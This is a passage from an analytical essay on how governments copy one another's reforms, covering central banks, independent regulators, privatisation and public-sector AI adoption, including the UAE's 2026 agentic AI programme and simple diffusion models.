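The four channels are more useful for governments because they distinguish a minister who has seen evidence from one who is following fashion. A single reform can still involve more than one channel. Chile copied Prussian training because it feared a war with Argentina, which was competition, with some learning from Prussia's victories. Its adoption of Prussia's spiked helmets was closer to emulation.

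### The newly found island

In 1997 John Meyer, John Boli, George Thomas and Francisco Ramirez imagined the discovery of an unknown society on an island. They thought they could predict much of its future without knowing anything about its history or culture. It would soon have a government with the usual ministries. Other states would recognise it, and the United Nations would admit it. Experts would measure its economy by the standard methods, and officials would take a census. The inhabitants would become citizens with familiar rights, and their children would go to schools much like everyone else's.

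The thought experiment illustrates what sociologists call world society theory, which holds that a state gets much of its structure from worldwide models of what a state should be, and less from its own needs. International organisations, scientists and consultants spread these models. If someone found the island today, its government would probably publish a national AI strategy within a few years, even if hardly any of its offices had computers.

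Simmons and colleagues, citing research by Meyer and others, report that all countries expanded mass schooling between 1950 and 1970, whatever their ideology, political system or level of development. This fits the theory, but schools are useful almost everywhere, so governments might have built them without any worldwide model. International treaties are a better test. Strang and Patricia Chang found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. A poor country that ratified such a treaty without spending more gained mainly reputation, and perhaps the goodwill of donors.

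Meyer and Brian Rowan had described this gap between form and practice in 1977. They argued that outsiders often expect an organisation to have certain departments, rules and qualified staff, but the official rules may hinder the people doing the work. The organisation can meet outsiders' expectations and still get its work done by keeping its formal structure separate from its daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school, for instance, has certified teachers and an official curriculum, but the head seldom checks closely what happens in each classroom, and everyone assumes in good faith that all is well.

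Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study the capability of governments in poor countries, have applied a similar idea to aid and reform. They call it isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that resemble venomous ones. A ministry of finance adopts a modern budget law, or a police force gets a new organisation chart, but neither does its job any better. Donors encourage this because they can easily check that a law has passed, but need years to find out whether officials follow it. An agency can therefore keep its funding by continually making visible reforms, and may never have to improve.

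An experiment in Rajasthan, India, shows how this can happen even when the reform is a machine. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster studied government nurses who often failed to turn up at their clinics. A charity gave some of the nurses machines that stamped the time and date, and the local health administration agreed to cut the pay of those who were absent too often. Attendance rose at first. The machines worked, but the administration excused more and more absences as "exempt days", so the improvement had vanished after about sixteen months.

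A benefits office could do the same with AI by buying a system, announcing that it had modernised, and letting its caseworkers decide claims as before. A count of such announcements would overstate delegation. Decoupling can also hide delegation, as when the law requires human review but the review is only nominal.

### Copying or a common cause?

The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that people who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain are not imitating one another. Governments can likewise adopt the same policy at the same time because they have all experienced the same event, such as a rise in oil prices. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, calls this "spurious diffusion".

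To separate the two, researchers usually estimate a country's chance of adopting a policy in each year, given that it has not done so yet. A typical equation is

$$h_i(t)=h_0(t)\,\exp\Big(\beta x_i(t)+\rho\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j(t-1)\Big)$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is country $i$'s yearly chance of adopting the policy, $h_0(t)$ is a baseline that every country shares, and $x_i(t)$ is the country's own circumstances, such as inflation or a change of government. The term $y_j(t-1)$ equals 1 if country $j$ had the policy a year earlier, and the weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much country $j$ should matter to country $i$. If $\rho$ is positive, country $i$ is more likely to adopt the policy when the countries that matter to it already have it, even allowing for its own circumstances.

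Researchers can test different channels by choosing different weights. To test for competition, they give more weight to countries that sell the same exports. For emulation, they can base the weights on shared language or religion, and for learning, they can take account of how well the policy turned out.

The method fails when countries that resemble each other also suffer the same shocks. If the price of coffee collapses, several Central American governments may run short of money and sell their telephone companies one after another. Unless $x_i(t)$ includes the price of coffee, the later sales will look like copies of the earlier ones. A flexible baseline can absorb a shock that hits all countries equally, but it will also absorb a worldwide fashion. The channels are also hard to tell apart, because neighbouring countries tend to trade with each other, speak the same language and borrow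 from the IMF in the same years.

Researchers can also test whether need predicts adoption. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker did this for American cities between 1880 and 1935, when many cities began to hire staff by examination. This was a form of delegation, because mayors gave up decisions about whom to employ. A city's characteristics, such as its size and share of immigrants, helped predict whether it would adopt the reform early in the period but not later, which suggests that hiring by examination had become the norm.

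The most convincing test would be an outside event that changed some governments' policy but not their neighbours', like the Finnish tax reform that Lyytikäinen studied. The main studies of central banks, regulators and privatisation lack a comparable event, so they may overstate how much governments copied one another.

### Central banks

An independent central bank sets interest rates without instructions from ministers. The main argument for independence is that ministers are tempted to cut rates before an election, which makes prices rise faster afterwards. Germany's central bank had long been independent, but most governments kept control of theirs until late in the twentieth century, when independence spread quickly. Sylvia Maxfield counted at least thirty countries that strengthened the legal independence of their central banks between 1990 and 1995, far more than in any earlier period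 of that length since the Second World War.

Simone Polillo and Mauro Guillén studied central bank independence in 71 countries from 1990 to 2000. Central banks became more independent in countries more exposed to foreign trade, foreign investment and lending by international organisations. Governments also tended to follow countries they traded with heavily and countries with a similar position in world trade. The result for lending fits coercion. The influence of countries with a similar trade position fits competition, though governments could also have been emulating countries they regarded as peers.

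The finding that governments followed particular trading partners and rivals is better evidence of competition than the finding about openness to trade. Simmons and colleagues warn against using openness to measure competition, because an open economy has nothing to respond to until its competitors change their policy.

*The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (Romelli, 2021) covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2017. It finds that outside pressure, especially an IMF loan, influences reform, and that countries move towards the practice of their region. According to a summary in the journal *Economic Policy*, joining a currency union also leads to reform, as expected, since the European Union required countries to make their central banks independent before they could adopt the euro. Reforms followed high inflation too, but not banking, currency or debt crises.

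High inflation can lead states to reform without copying one another, and in the 1970s it hit many countries at once, like the rain in Weber's example. But it can't explain why countries in the same region converged despite having different inflation rates. Outside pressure and inflation mattered more in developing countries, while reform in rich countries depended more on economic growth, changes of cabinet and how divided the government was. A single account of why states gave up control of interest rates would miss these differences.

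A central bank's legal independence did not always mean independence in practice. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central bank laws with how often governments replaced the bank's governor. Argentina had replaced its governor almost once a year on average since 1950. More legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors later found that legal reform reduced inflation mainly in countries with moderate limits on political power. Politicians could apparently ignore the law where limits were weak, and policy was probably reasonable already where they were strong.

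Turkey, an extreme case, gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, during an IMF programme. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Anyone who looked only at the 2001 law would have counted Turkey among the countries that had delegated decisions about interest rates.

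Some governments have reversed the delegation openly. Argentina made its central bank independent in 1992, but in 2010 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner removed the bank's governor after he refused to hand over reserves to pay government debt. Two years later Argentina changed the law to give the bank more goals and let the government borrow more from it. *Institutional Metamorphosis* (Glinavos 2019) describes calls from both left and right to bring central banks back under political control. In August 2025 Donald Trump became the first American president to try to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve. These cases are exceptions so far. Romelli describes a rise in independence over about fifty years that has only recently come under pressure.

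### Independent regulators

A company that builds a power station can't move it, so it may worry that the government will promise a fair price for electricity and then cut the price once the station is running. A regulator that ministers can't easily overrule makes the promise more believable. This gives a government that privatises electricity or telephones a good reason to delegate, whatever other governments do.

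*Regulation in the Age of Globalization* (Gilardi, Jordana and Levi-Faur, 2006) counts regulatory agencies in seven sectors of 36 countries. The number rose from 23 in 1986 to 169 at the end of 2002, or from 9% to 67% of the 252 there would be if every country had one in every sector. *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín) extends the count to 48 countries and 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007, and describes the independent agency as having become the "appropriate model" across countries and sectors.

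Gilardi's 2005 study is the most detailed test of why governments delegated regulation to agencies. It covers seventeen western European countries from about 1950 to 2002 and seven areas of regulation, from telephones and electricity to food safety. Governments created 77 agencies in the 117 combinations of country and area that he analysed. He compared three explanations: each country's own problems, pressure from the European Union, and emulation.

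All three have some support. Governments were more likely to create an agency when they privatised a utility or opened it to competition. Opening a market had a strong effect only where a government could change policy easily, because investors already had some protection against sudden changes where it needed the agreement of several parties or chambers. Governments were also more likely to delegate if they expected to lose office and not return soon, because an independent agency would be harder for their opponents to control. A government can have this motive without copying another state, and might one day use an AI system in the same way, to make its rules hard for its successors to undo.

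The clearest sign of outside pressure is a 1997 European directive on telecommunications. It required governments that still owned or controlled a telephone company, as most did, to separate regulation from ownership, though it did not require independent agencies as such. In Gilardi's model, the yearly chance of creating an agency was 0.03 without the directive and 0.42 with it, with everything else held constant. This was an unusual kind of coercion, because the governments under pressure had helped make the rules.

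Gilardi measured emulation by the share of possible agencies that already existed. Within a given area of regulation, the predicted yearly chance of a new agency was 0.03 when 10% of them existed, 0.11 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. Only the ratios mean much, because the levels depend on the values he chose for the other variables. A government was about ten times as likely to create an agency when almost all the others had one as when few did.

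Gilardi reads this as emulation because his measure counts every existing agency equally, whereas governments that were learning would pay more attention to the successful ones. But a simple count can't rule out competition for investors, or a sudden change that pushed all of western Europe in the same direction. His model allows the chance of adoption to rise smoothly over time, which accounts only for slow trends. He also tried counting agencies across all areas, across economic or social regulation, and across narrower groups. Each count predicts adoption on its own, but the three are so closely correlated that none is statistically significant when he includes them all. The study is good evidence that governments became more likely to create agencies as agencies became more common, but weaker evidence that ministers created them for the sake of appearance.

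Some copying happened within particular sectors rather than between whole governments. *The Diffusion of Regulatory Capitalism in Latin America* (Jordana and Levi-Faur, 2005) found that a country was more likely to create an agency in a sector if it already had agencies in other sectors, and if other countries already had one in the same sector. Telecommunications officials meet their foreign counterparts at conferences and read the same reports. If AI spreads in a similar way, a tax office could get the idea of using it from a foreign tax office without its prime minister having considered it.

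Here too, the law is an unreliable guide to practice. Martino Maggetti compared western European regulators' legal independence with how freely they actually worked, and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. A regulator with a fixed term and its own budget may still do what the minister wants. Another may have weak legal protection but so much expertise that ministers usually leave it alone, so the government has delegated more than its laws suggest.

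Governments have also taken powers back. In December 2024 Mexico changed its constitution to abolish seven autonomous bodies, including its competition and telecommunications regulators, and moved their work to new bodies closer to the government. In February 2025 Trump ordered American regulators that had been largely independent to submit their important rules to the White House for review.

Donahue reports that 36 American states adopted "sunset" laws between 1976 and 1982. Under these laws, an agency or programme expires unless the legislature renews it. By 1989 a third of those states had abandoned them, presumably because the laws did not suit them. Researchers who stopped counting in 1982 would have seen rapid adoption that looked permanent.

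### Privatisation

Privatisation goes further than the other two reforms, because the state sells the company along with the right to decide how to run it. Simmons and colleagues describe it as an unorthodox idea in Margaret Thatcher's 1979 manifesto that became a major part of economic policy in rich and poor countries over the next twenty years. Adoption followed the S-shaped curve typical of innovations, with a few early adopters, then a rush, then a levelling off. It started earlier and went further in western and eastern Europe, North America and Latin America than elsewhere.

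In a 2004 study of industrial and Latin American countries in the 1980s and 1990s, Covadonga Meseguer tested whether governments were learning about privatisation. She treated each government as if it used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs from results at home, in its region and around the world. Simmons and colleagues cite the study among research that points to strong learning from neighbours. But economic growth is a noisy signal of whether privatisation worked. If a neighbour sold its state companies and then grew because oil became cheaper, ministers might draw the wrong lesson, though they would still be learning from results.

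There is also evidence of coercion. Nancy Brune, Geoffrey Garrett and Bruce Kogut studied up to 96 countries between 1985 and 1999 and found that for every dollar a developing country owed the IMF, it later sold roughly 50 cents more in state assets. The Fund favoured privatisation and often asked for it. But a government that owes the IMF money is usually short of cash, and might sell a telephone company to raise money without being asked. The link may therefore reflect pressure from the Fund or simply the governments' need for cash.

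Selling a company did not always end the state's control of it. Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio found that, at the end of 2000, governments were still the largest shareholder or held special powers in about 62% of the privatised companies they examined in rich countries. Gilardi shows that in 1999, after years of privatisation, eight of the fifteen EU countries still owned more than half of their main telephone operator. By 2002, five still did. France held 54% of its operator that year, even though the company had had private shareholders since 1997. These governments had privatised by most official counts, but they could still appoint directors and block decisions they disliked.

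Several governments have bought or seized companies that their predecessors sold. Argentina privatised its oil company, YPF, in the 1990s and took back 51% of it in 2012. Bolivia brought its gas industry back under state control in 2006. Britain privatised its railways in the 1990s, and in May 2025 it began to return the remaining private passenger operators in England to public ownership under a 2024 law. Gilardi points out that a wave of nationalisation preceded the wave of privatisation, so he thinks it would be bold to claim that independent regulators are here to stay.

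These reversals were easier because people who could do the work were still available. When Argentina took control of YPF, the company still had its engineers and geologists, and when Britain took over a train operator, the drivers and signallers kept working. Some of the expertise had moved from ministries to companies or agencies, where governments could still find it. A government that had let an AI system handle disability claims for fifteen years might find that nobody was left who knew how to do the work.

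## What is driving governments to adopt AI so far?

If firms adopt AI because they would otherwise lose business to competitors, they should be well ahead of public bodies, which have no competitors. The available figures don't show such a lead.

Annual surveys by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, show that the share of firms with at least ten employees using some form of AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from 41% to 55%. In March 2024, Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi surveyed 576 public managers in seven EU countries for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?*, 2024). About 52% said their organisation had at least one AI project in full use.

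Large firms are the fairer comparison, because about four in five of the managers who gave a number of projects worked in organisations with more than 100 employees. But the two surveys measured different things. Eurostat asks firms about particular technologies, while the public managers read a broad definition of AI that included search engines and virtual assistants. The managers also came from an online panel and were not a representative sample. Eurostat found that only about 6% of Polish firms used AI in 2024, yet more than half of the Polish managers reported an AI project. Polish public bodies were surely not that far ahead of Polish firms, so most of the gap must come from how the surveys were done.

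British figures have the same problem. In autumn 2023, 37% of the 87 government bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey had deployed AI, compared with about 9% of British firms, but the government bodies were much larger than the typical firm. A proper comparison would ask the same question of organisations of the same size in both sectors. Until someone makes one, the figures show at most that public bodies are not far behind firms.

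Eleven American federal agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, and their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. None of these figures measures how much governments delegate to AI. A tool that summarises meetings counts as one use, and so does a system that in effect decides benefit claims. The European managers reported less AI in policy decisions than in services to citizens or in internal work.

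### What European managers report

Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi also asked managers to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that their organisation had "extensively adopted AI" in services, internal operations and policy decisions. They then estimated how this score varied with 14 possible influences on adoption, four of which came from outside the organisation.

| Outside influence | With managers' attitudes to AI | With internal factors added | With controls for country, job and size |
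|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens want AI services | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Support from national government | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Involvement of private companies | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Use of AI by similar organisations | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

*Standardised coefficients from Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi. In the last two columns, only the coefficients for citizens' wishes are statistically significant.*

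When a manager's belief in public demand is one standard deviation higher, the adoption score is 0.13 standard deviations higher on average, which is a modest link. Adoption was more strongly linked to expected benefits (a coefficient of 0.22) and a clear AI strategy (0.18), and it was not linked to the size of the budget.

National government and private companies seem to influence adoption until the model includes internal factors such as strategy and expertise. They may work through those factors, for example when a ministry pays for training that leads to adoption. If so, the results that include internal factors understate their influence. The coefficient for use by similar organisations is close to zero even without those factors.

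This is weaker evidence against competition than it looks, because it rests on a poor question. Managers rated AI adoption in similar organisations from 0 (much less than in their own) to 10 (much more), so their answers depended on adoption in their own organisation as well as in the others. A manager whose office has adopted a lot of AI will tend to give a low number, which can hide the effect of copying.

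Let $p$ be the level of adoption among similar organisations and $a$ the level in the manager's own, so that the question measures $p-a$. Suppose that each organisation copies half of what the others do, so that $a = 0.5p + e$, where $e$ stands for everything else and is unrelated to $p$. If $p$ has a variance of 1 and $e$ a variance of 0.25, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,\,p-a)=\mathrm{Cov}(a,p)-\mathrm{Var}(a)=0.5-0.5=0$$

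In this example, an organisation's adoption correlates at about 0.7 with its peers' adoption, but answers to the survey question would show no link. The question also doesn't mention competition or foreign governments, and a manager in a Dutch town hall was probably thinking of neighbouring towns when answering it.

The finding about citizens has weaknesses too. On average, managers gave 3.85 out of 7 to the statement that citizens want AI in public services, slightly below the neutral point of 4, so the survey does not show strong public demand. Managers who perceived more demand did report more adoption, but adoption may have led them to perceive that demand, since managers who have bought an AI system have a reason to believe that people want it.

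### Consultants and clients in Canada

Madan and Ashok (2024), in *Making Sense of AI Benefits*, studied what leads Canadian officials to think AI is beneficial, a judgment that comes before any decision to adopt it. They adapted the sociologists' list of pressures, analysed 272 survey responses from federal, provincial and municipal government, and interviewed 38 people.

Only pressure from public demands and expectations had a clear link with perceived benefits, with a coefficient of 0.208. The coefficients for imitation (0.066), professional networks (0.060) and political mandates (0.017) were too small to distinguish from zero. As in Europe, the measure of imitation was imperfect, because it combined competition with changes in the economy and the population, and covered new technologies in general.

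Officials who said that consultants drive the adoption of new technologies also reported more of every other pressure, though some respondents may simply agree with any statement that something drives technology. The links were strongest with imitation (0.323) and political mandates (0.320) and weakest with public demand (0.129). Madan and Ashok conclude that consultants influence perceived benefits through public demand, but this route accounts for only about a quarter of consultants' total estimated effect (0.129 × 0.208, or about 0.027, out of 0.113). That total falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

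In interviews, one official said that no minister had ever told the department to use machine learning, and another said that politicians saw AI as a political risk. Several interviewees described chief information officers who competed to show off the latest technology, or senior managers who had read about AI in a business magazine. One of them attributed this to "hype." But most interviewees thought this pressure was weak, mainly because few other public bodies had shown that AI was worth having.

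Imitation may have been weak because there was little to imitate, which may no longer be the case. Madan and Ashok collected their responses between April and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. If that was the reason, imitation could become much stronger once a few agencies report good results. The Canadian finding is therefore evidence about an early stage of adoption, and it would be a mistake to assume that it will hold later.

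A more basic limit is that both surveys measured managers' beliefs only once, so they can't show whether the pressure or the adoption came first. They also can't detect selection by elimination, because agencies that have closed can't respond. A better study would follow the same agencies for several years, record who makes their decisions, and measure foreign agencies' actions separately from managers' views of them.

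Competition between officials may be easier to find than competition between organisations. Madan and Ashok cite a 2019 case study that identifies "political tournaments" between local agencies in China as one cause of AI adoption. In these tournaments, superiors compare local officials and promote those who do best. This is yardstick competition with superiors instead of voters making the comparison, and it can be intense even though no local government is in danger of disappearing.

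### Ninety-five national strategies

National AI strategies are the clearest case of governments doing the same thing within a few years. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for strategies in 205 countries. Canada published what many regard as the first in 2017. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had one, rising to 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Another 30 were preparing one.

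The number of countries with an AI strategy rose by about 12 a year up to 2020 and by 9 or 10 a year afterwards. If each new strategy had made the next more likely, adoption should have sped up until about half of all countries had one, but it was fastest before a quarter did. Adoption also didn't jump immediately after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The early burst and the steady growth that followed fit a common cause, such as excitement about AI in the late 2010s, at least as well as they fit governments copying each other. Countries with enough staff to write a strategy may also have done so first.

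Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national AI strategies. Support for research appears in 71 and ethical use in 68. In 59, the government wants its country to become a leader in AI, which most will not achieve. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15, although some governments cover security in separate defence strategies. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation.

This pattern looks like emulation, because the items that nearly every government includes in its strategy are easy to promise. Almost nobody objects to ethics or research, whereas a commitment to consult the public gives critics something to hold the government to. But governments that had never read one another's strategies might also have chosen to support research, so the contents alone can't establish emulation. Faveri and Bhasin say that the causes of the convergence remain underexplored.

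The direction of influence can also be unclear. African strategies closely match the African Union's, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little expertise drew on the regional text. But the African Union adopted its strategy only in 2024, after Mauritius had published one in 2018 and Egypt in 2021, so some of the influence may have gone from the members to the union.

A government can also carry out most of a typical AI strategy without delegating any decisions to AI. It can fund university research, train engineers and publish ethical principles while caseworkers still decide every benefit claim. Some strategies do cover administration. In 2024, for instance, Bangladesh and Israel both described automation as a way to improve public services. But we can learn very little about how many governments let AI make decisions by counting strategies, which mainly shows how many want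 to be seen to have an AI policy.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has announced a plan that is much closer to delegation. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the plan, which the cabinet adopted in April 2026. Within two years, half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations are to run on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The stated purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making".

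The UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said its government would be the first in the world to do this on a large scale. He also said he would assess ministers and heads of agencies on how quickly they made the change and how well they mastered the tools. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) reports that the quality of implementation would also be assessed.

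The first results were modest. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) shows that on 12 May officials were still working out what the project would require. Eight days later the government presented four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them as mostly helping staff. The tax agent is meant to improve data checks, and the customer service agent finds information for employees serving customers. These agents are near the advice end of the scale from advice to unreviewed decisions.

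The UAE's ambitions kept growing. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each set a target of 75% and created awards for the best agents their staff built, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. In September the cabinet acquired an AI adviser (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

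The cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November 2026. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, lists the targets. Besides the 50%, the government wants to train 80,000 federal employees, at least halve the time its operations take, and improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%. The cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which agencies will build and run their agents. Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for government services in their own words, is due to open to the public in March 2027.

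Several of these targets are hard to interpret. If an office already decides 95% of its cases correctly, a 90% improvement can only mean cutting its errors from 5% to 0.5%. The 50% target depends on what the government counts. An agency with ten procedures might make 95% of its decisions through one of them. It could convert five of the others and report that it had reached 50%, though AI would handle fewer than 5% of its decisions. The wording has also softened. In April the government spoke of autonomous decisions, but the November target is for models "supported by" agentic AI, which could describe an office where people still decide everything.

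### Which pressures are at work in the Emirates?

Imitation can't explain why a government is the first to do something. The Emirates' claim to be first is debatable, since Albania had announced an AI "minister" for public procurement in September 2025, but its government clearly wants to be first. Sheikh Mohammed called the project "a model that will inspire the world". Prestige is therefore pushing the leader, which wants other states to emulate it, as well as any followers.

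Ministers describe AI adoption as a competition between states. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, who warned that governments that fall behind risk "a widening capability gap" and said that early adopters would lead international indexes of governance and competitiveness. In WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026), the minister in charge of the project cites a Microsoft report that ranks the Emirates first in the world for AI adoption. That ranking measures how many people use AI, so it is weak evidence of how the government makes decisions. A state that slips down an index may lose some prestige and perhaps some investors, but it is no more likely to cease to exist.

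The Emirates also has more reason than most countries to compete for residents and capital. Nearly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, many of whom could leave if another country treated them better. If this competition leads governments anywhere to delegate to AI, it should do so there. For the same reason, the Emirates is a poor guide to countries where most residents are natives who intend to stay.

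The Emirates rates ministers on how fast they adopt AI, a form of yardstick competition inside one government that may be the programme's most powerful feature. A minister who moves slowly could lose her job to someone faster, which is about as close as the programme comes to selection by elimination. But a useless AI system would reduce a firm's profits, whereas a minister earns credit for adoption itself. She could do well for two years by installing agents that save no money, unless her superiors also look closely at quality.

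Other features of the project can be explained without competition from a rival. The government expects lower costs and faster service, and it says it will extend the project in stages according to how well the agents perform. If it does so honestly, it will be learning from its own results.

It is harder to establish that other states are following the Emirates than that agencies inside the federation are. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that the council used an agentic AI platform in September, but Abu Dhabi is one of the seven emirates and had its own plans for an AI-enabled government before April. Good evidence of copying would be a foreign government that set a similar target and could be shown to have taken the idea from the Emirates.

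The earlier spread of AI ministers gives some idea of how quickly other governments might follow a first adopter. The Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017. France appointed a junior minister for AI in 2024, and Canada and Kazakhstan created full ministerial posts in 2025. Even this easy, visible step took seven or eight years to reach those countries, and they may well have taken it because of ChatGPT rather than the Emirates' example.

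### More claims than officials can read

Some pressure to delegate to AI comes from a government's own citizens. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) point out, for example, that people can use AI to file claims, so caseloads may rise faster than officials can handle them.

Forms deter many people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. In Britain, only about 65% of the pensioner households entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for people on low incomes, receive it. If AI assistants that fill in the form raised this to 80%, the number of recipients would grow by 23%. This would help pensioners, but the benefits office would have to read all the new claims. AI also makes it easier to appeal, to complain, and to submit claims with little merit. A British service called Objector already uses AI to write objections to planning applications.

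A small increase in claims can overwhelm an office that is only just keeping up. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and can decide 1,050. If AI raises the number of claims by 20%, the office falls behind by 150 a week. After a year it has a backlog of 7,800 claims, and a new claimant waits more than seven weeks before anyone opens her file. To keep pace, the office would need about 14% more staff, and more still if the claims became longer.

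Faced with this, a government could hire people, simplify the rules, or make claiming harder again. Hiring takes money and months, and simpler rules may require a new law. An AI system that reads the claims and recommends a decision can look like the quickest solution. Staff can then gradually come to approve its recommendations without really checking them. Quick automated refusals might also lead to equally quick automated appeals, setting off a contest between the office and its claimants.

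This pressure comes from an agency's own caseload and involves no foreign government. It could easily be mistaken for policy diffusion, because people in most countries gained access to similar chatbots at about the same time. If tax and benefits offices in twenty countries automated within a few years of one another, each might simply be responding to its own claims. Comparing caseloads can help distinguish the two explanations. If caseloads are the cause, agencies whose claims rose most should automate first, whatever their foreign counterparts are doing, and agencies that don't take claims from the public should feel little of this pressure.

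So far this is more a well-founded expectation than a measured effect. Claims can rise for many other reasons, including recessions and ageing populations, and an office rarely knows whether a claimant had help from AI. The European and Canadian surveys fit the idea loosely, since both found that the public mattered more than other organisations did, but they asked about demand for better services, not a flood of paperwork.

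### Suppliers who have to sell

Governments buy much of their AI from firms that compete in a market. Selection can therefore act on these firms, even though it hardly acts on the states that buy from them.

AI companies are competing on price for government customers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to American federal agencies for $1, and Google then offered its own for 47 cents per agency. The companies presumably expected to earn more once officials relied on the product. At these prices, even an agency that would never have asked for a large AI budget could start using AI.

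A supplier can also add AI to software that an agency already uses. Suppose every benefits office buys its case management system on a five-year contract, and from now on every system on sale recommends a decision for each claim. Within five years every office would have the feature, without any office closing or any minister looking at what other countries do. Offices might not follow the recommendations, but they would have to opt out of using AI rather than opt in.

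Software that sells well to governments does not always work well for citizens, because ministries choose benefits software and its decisions affect claimants. If ministers can see a system's price and processing time but not how many claims it wrongly refuses, suppliers may win contracts with systems that are cheap, fast and often wrong.

Consultants connect governments with suppliers and with other governments. Madan and Ashok trace their influence in Canada to a royal commission in the 1960s that encouraged the government to adopt modern management methods. Later governments outsourced important computer systems and lost much of their expertise. Officials then turned to consultants for advice on what to buy, sometimes to the firms that already ran their systems. Because the same large firms advise many governments and reuse their templates, two ministries can have similar AI systems without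 knowing about each other.

Suppliers are clearly involved in the Emirates' adoption of AI too. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 national and international AI partners were the first to join FedAI, two days after the cabinet approved it. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports that the nine companies will help train federal employees. Those companies have a commercial interest in which AI products officials come to want. However, the government has kept some control, since it plans to run at least 90% of its agents on its own secure infrastructure.

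A government is also an unusually powerful customer. It can require by contract that the software only advise, or refuse to buy until the supplier shows how often the system is wrong, and suppliers that want the business will adapt. To set such conditions well, it needs staff who understand AI. In the European survey, in-house expertise was associated with more adoption even after controlling for the other influences, while the involvement of private companies was not. Expertise therefore does not necessarily make an agency hold back from AI, but it puts the agency in a much better position to decide for itself what to delegate.

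## Is copying a weaker or a stronger force than market selection?

Copying can be much faster than selection, because a government can copy another's practice in the time it takes to pass a law or sign a contract, while selection happens only as organisations fail. But the strength of copying also depends on whether it spreads practices that work, how much of a practice it carries over, and whether a government can refuse to copy.

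### Speed without deaths

Suppose that a share $x$ of states delegate benefit claims to AI, and that their results are better than other states' by an amount $D$. Each government compares itself with another state, chosen at random, $r$ times a year. If the other state delegates and its own does not, it switches with probability $kD$, where $k$ measures how strongly governments react to a difference in results. The states that don't delegate are a share $1-x$ of the total, and a share $x$ of their comparisons are with states that do. The share that delegates therefore grows at the rate

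$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,(1-x)\,x\,kD = rkD\,x(1-x)$$

This is the replicator equation again, with $rkD$ in place of the extra death rate $s$, but no state has to die. If governments make two serious comparisons a year and switch after a quarter of those that favour delegation, $rkD$ is 0.5. Delegation then takes $\ln(81)/0.5$, or about nine years, to spread from 10% to 90% of states. At the halfway point, about 25 of the world's 200 or so states would be switching each year.

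Governments don't have to copy carefully for this to work. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, use a rule in which a person who meets someone else adopts that person's behaviour with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\beta\,(w_m-w_f)\right]$$

Here $w_m$ is the other person's payoff, $w_f$ is the learner's own, and $\beta$ measures how strongly learners prefer success. Under this rule people often copy someone who is doing worse. But the random switches in each direction cancel out on average, and if two behaviours' payoffs differ by $D$, the better one spreads at the rate $r\beta D\,x(1-x)$.

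The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and probably high. Regulatory agencies rose from 9% to 67% of the possible total between 1986 and 2002, and the number of countries with national AI strategies rose from 49 to 95 between 2020 and 2025. Both increases fit a rate of roughly 0.2 a year. Even that rate may overstate copying, since common causes probably explain part of both increases.

| What drives the spread | Yearly rate | Years from 10% to 90% |
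|---|---|---|
| State deaths since 1815 | 0.001 | 4,400 |
| Firm closures, with a large disadvantage | 0.10 | 44 |
| Copying at the pace of regulators and AI strategies | 0.20 | 22 |
| Copying at the assumed pace | 0.50 | 9 |

*The first two rows assume that new organisations resemble existing ones.*

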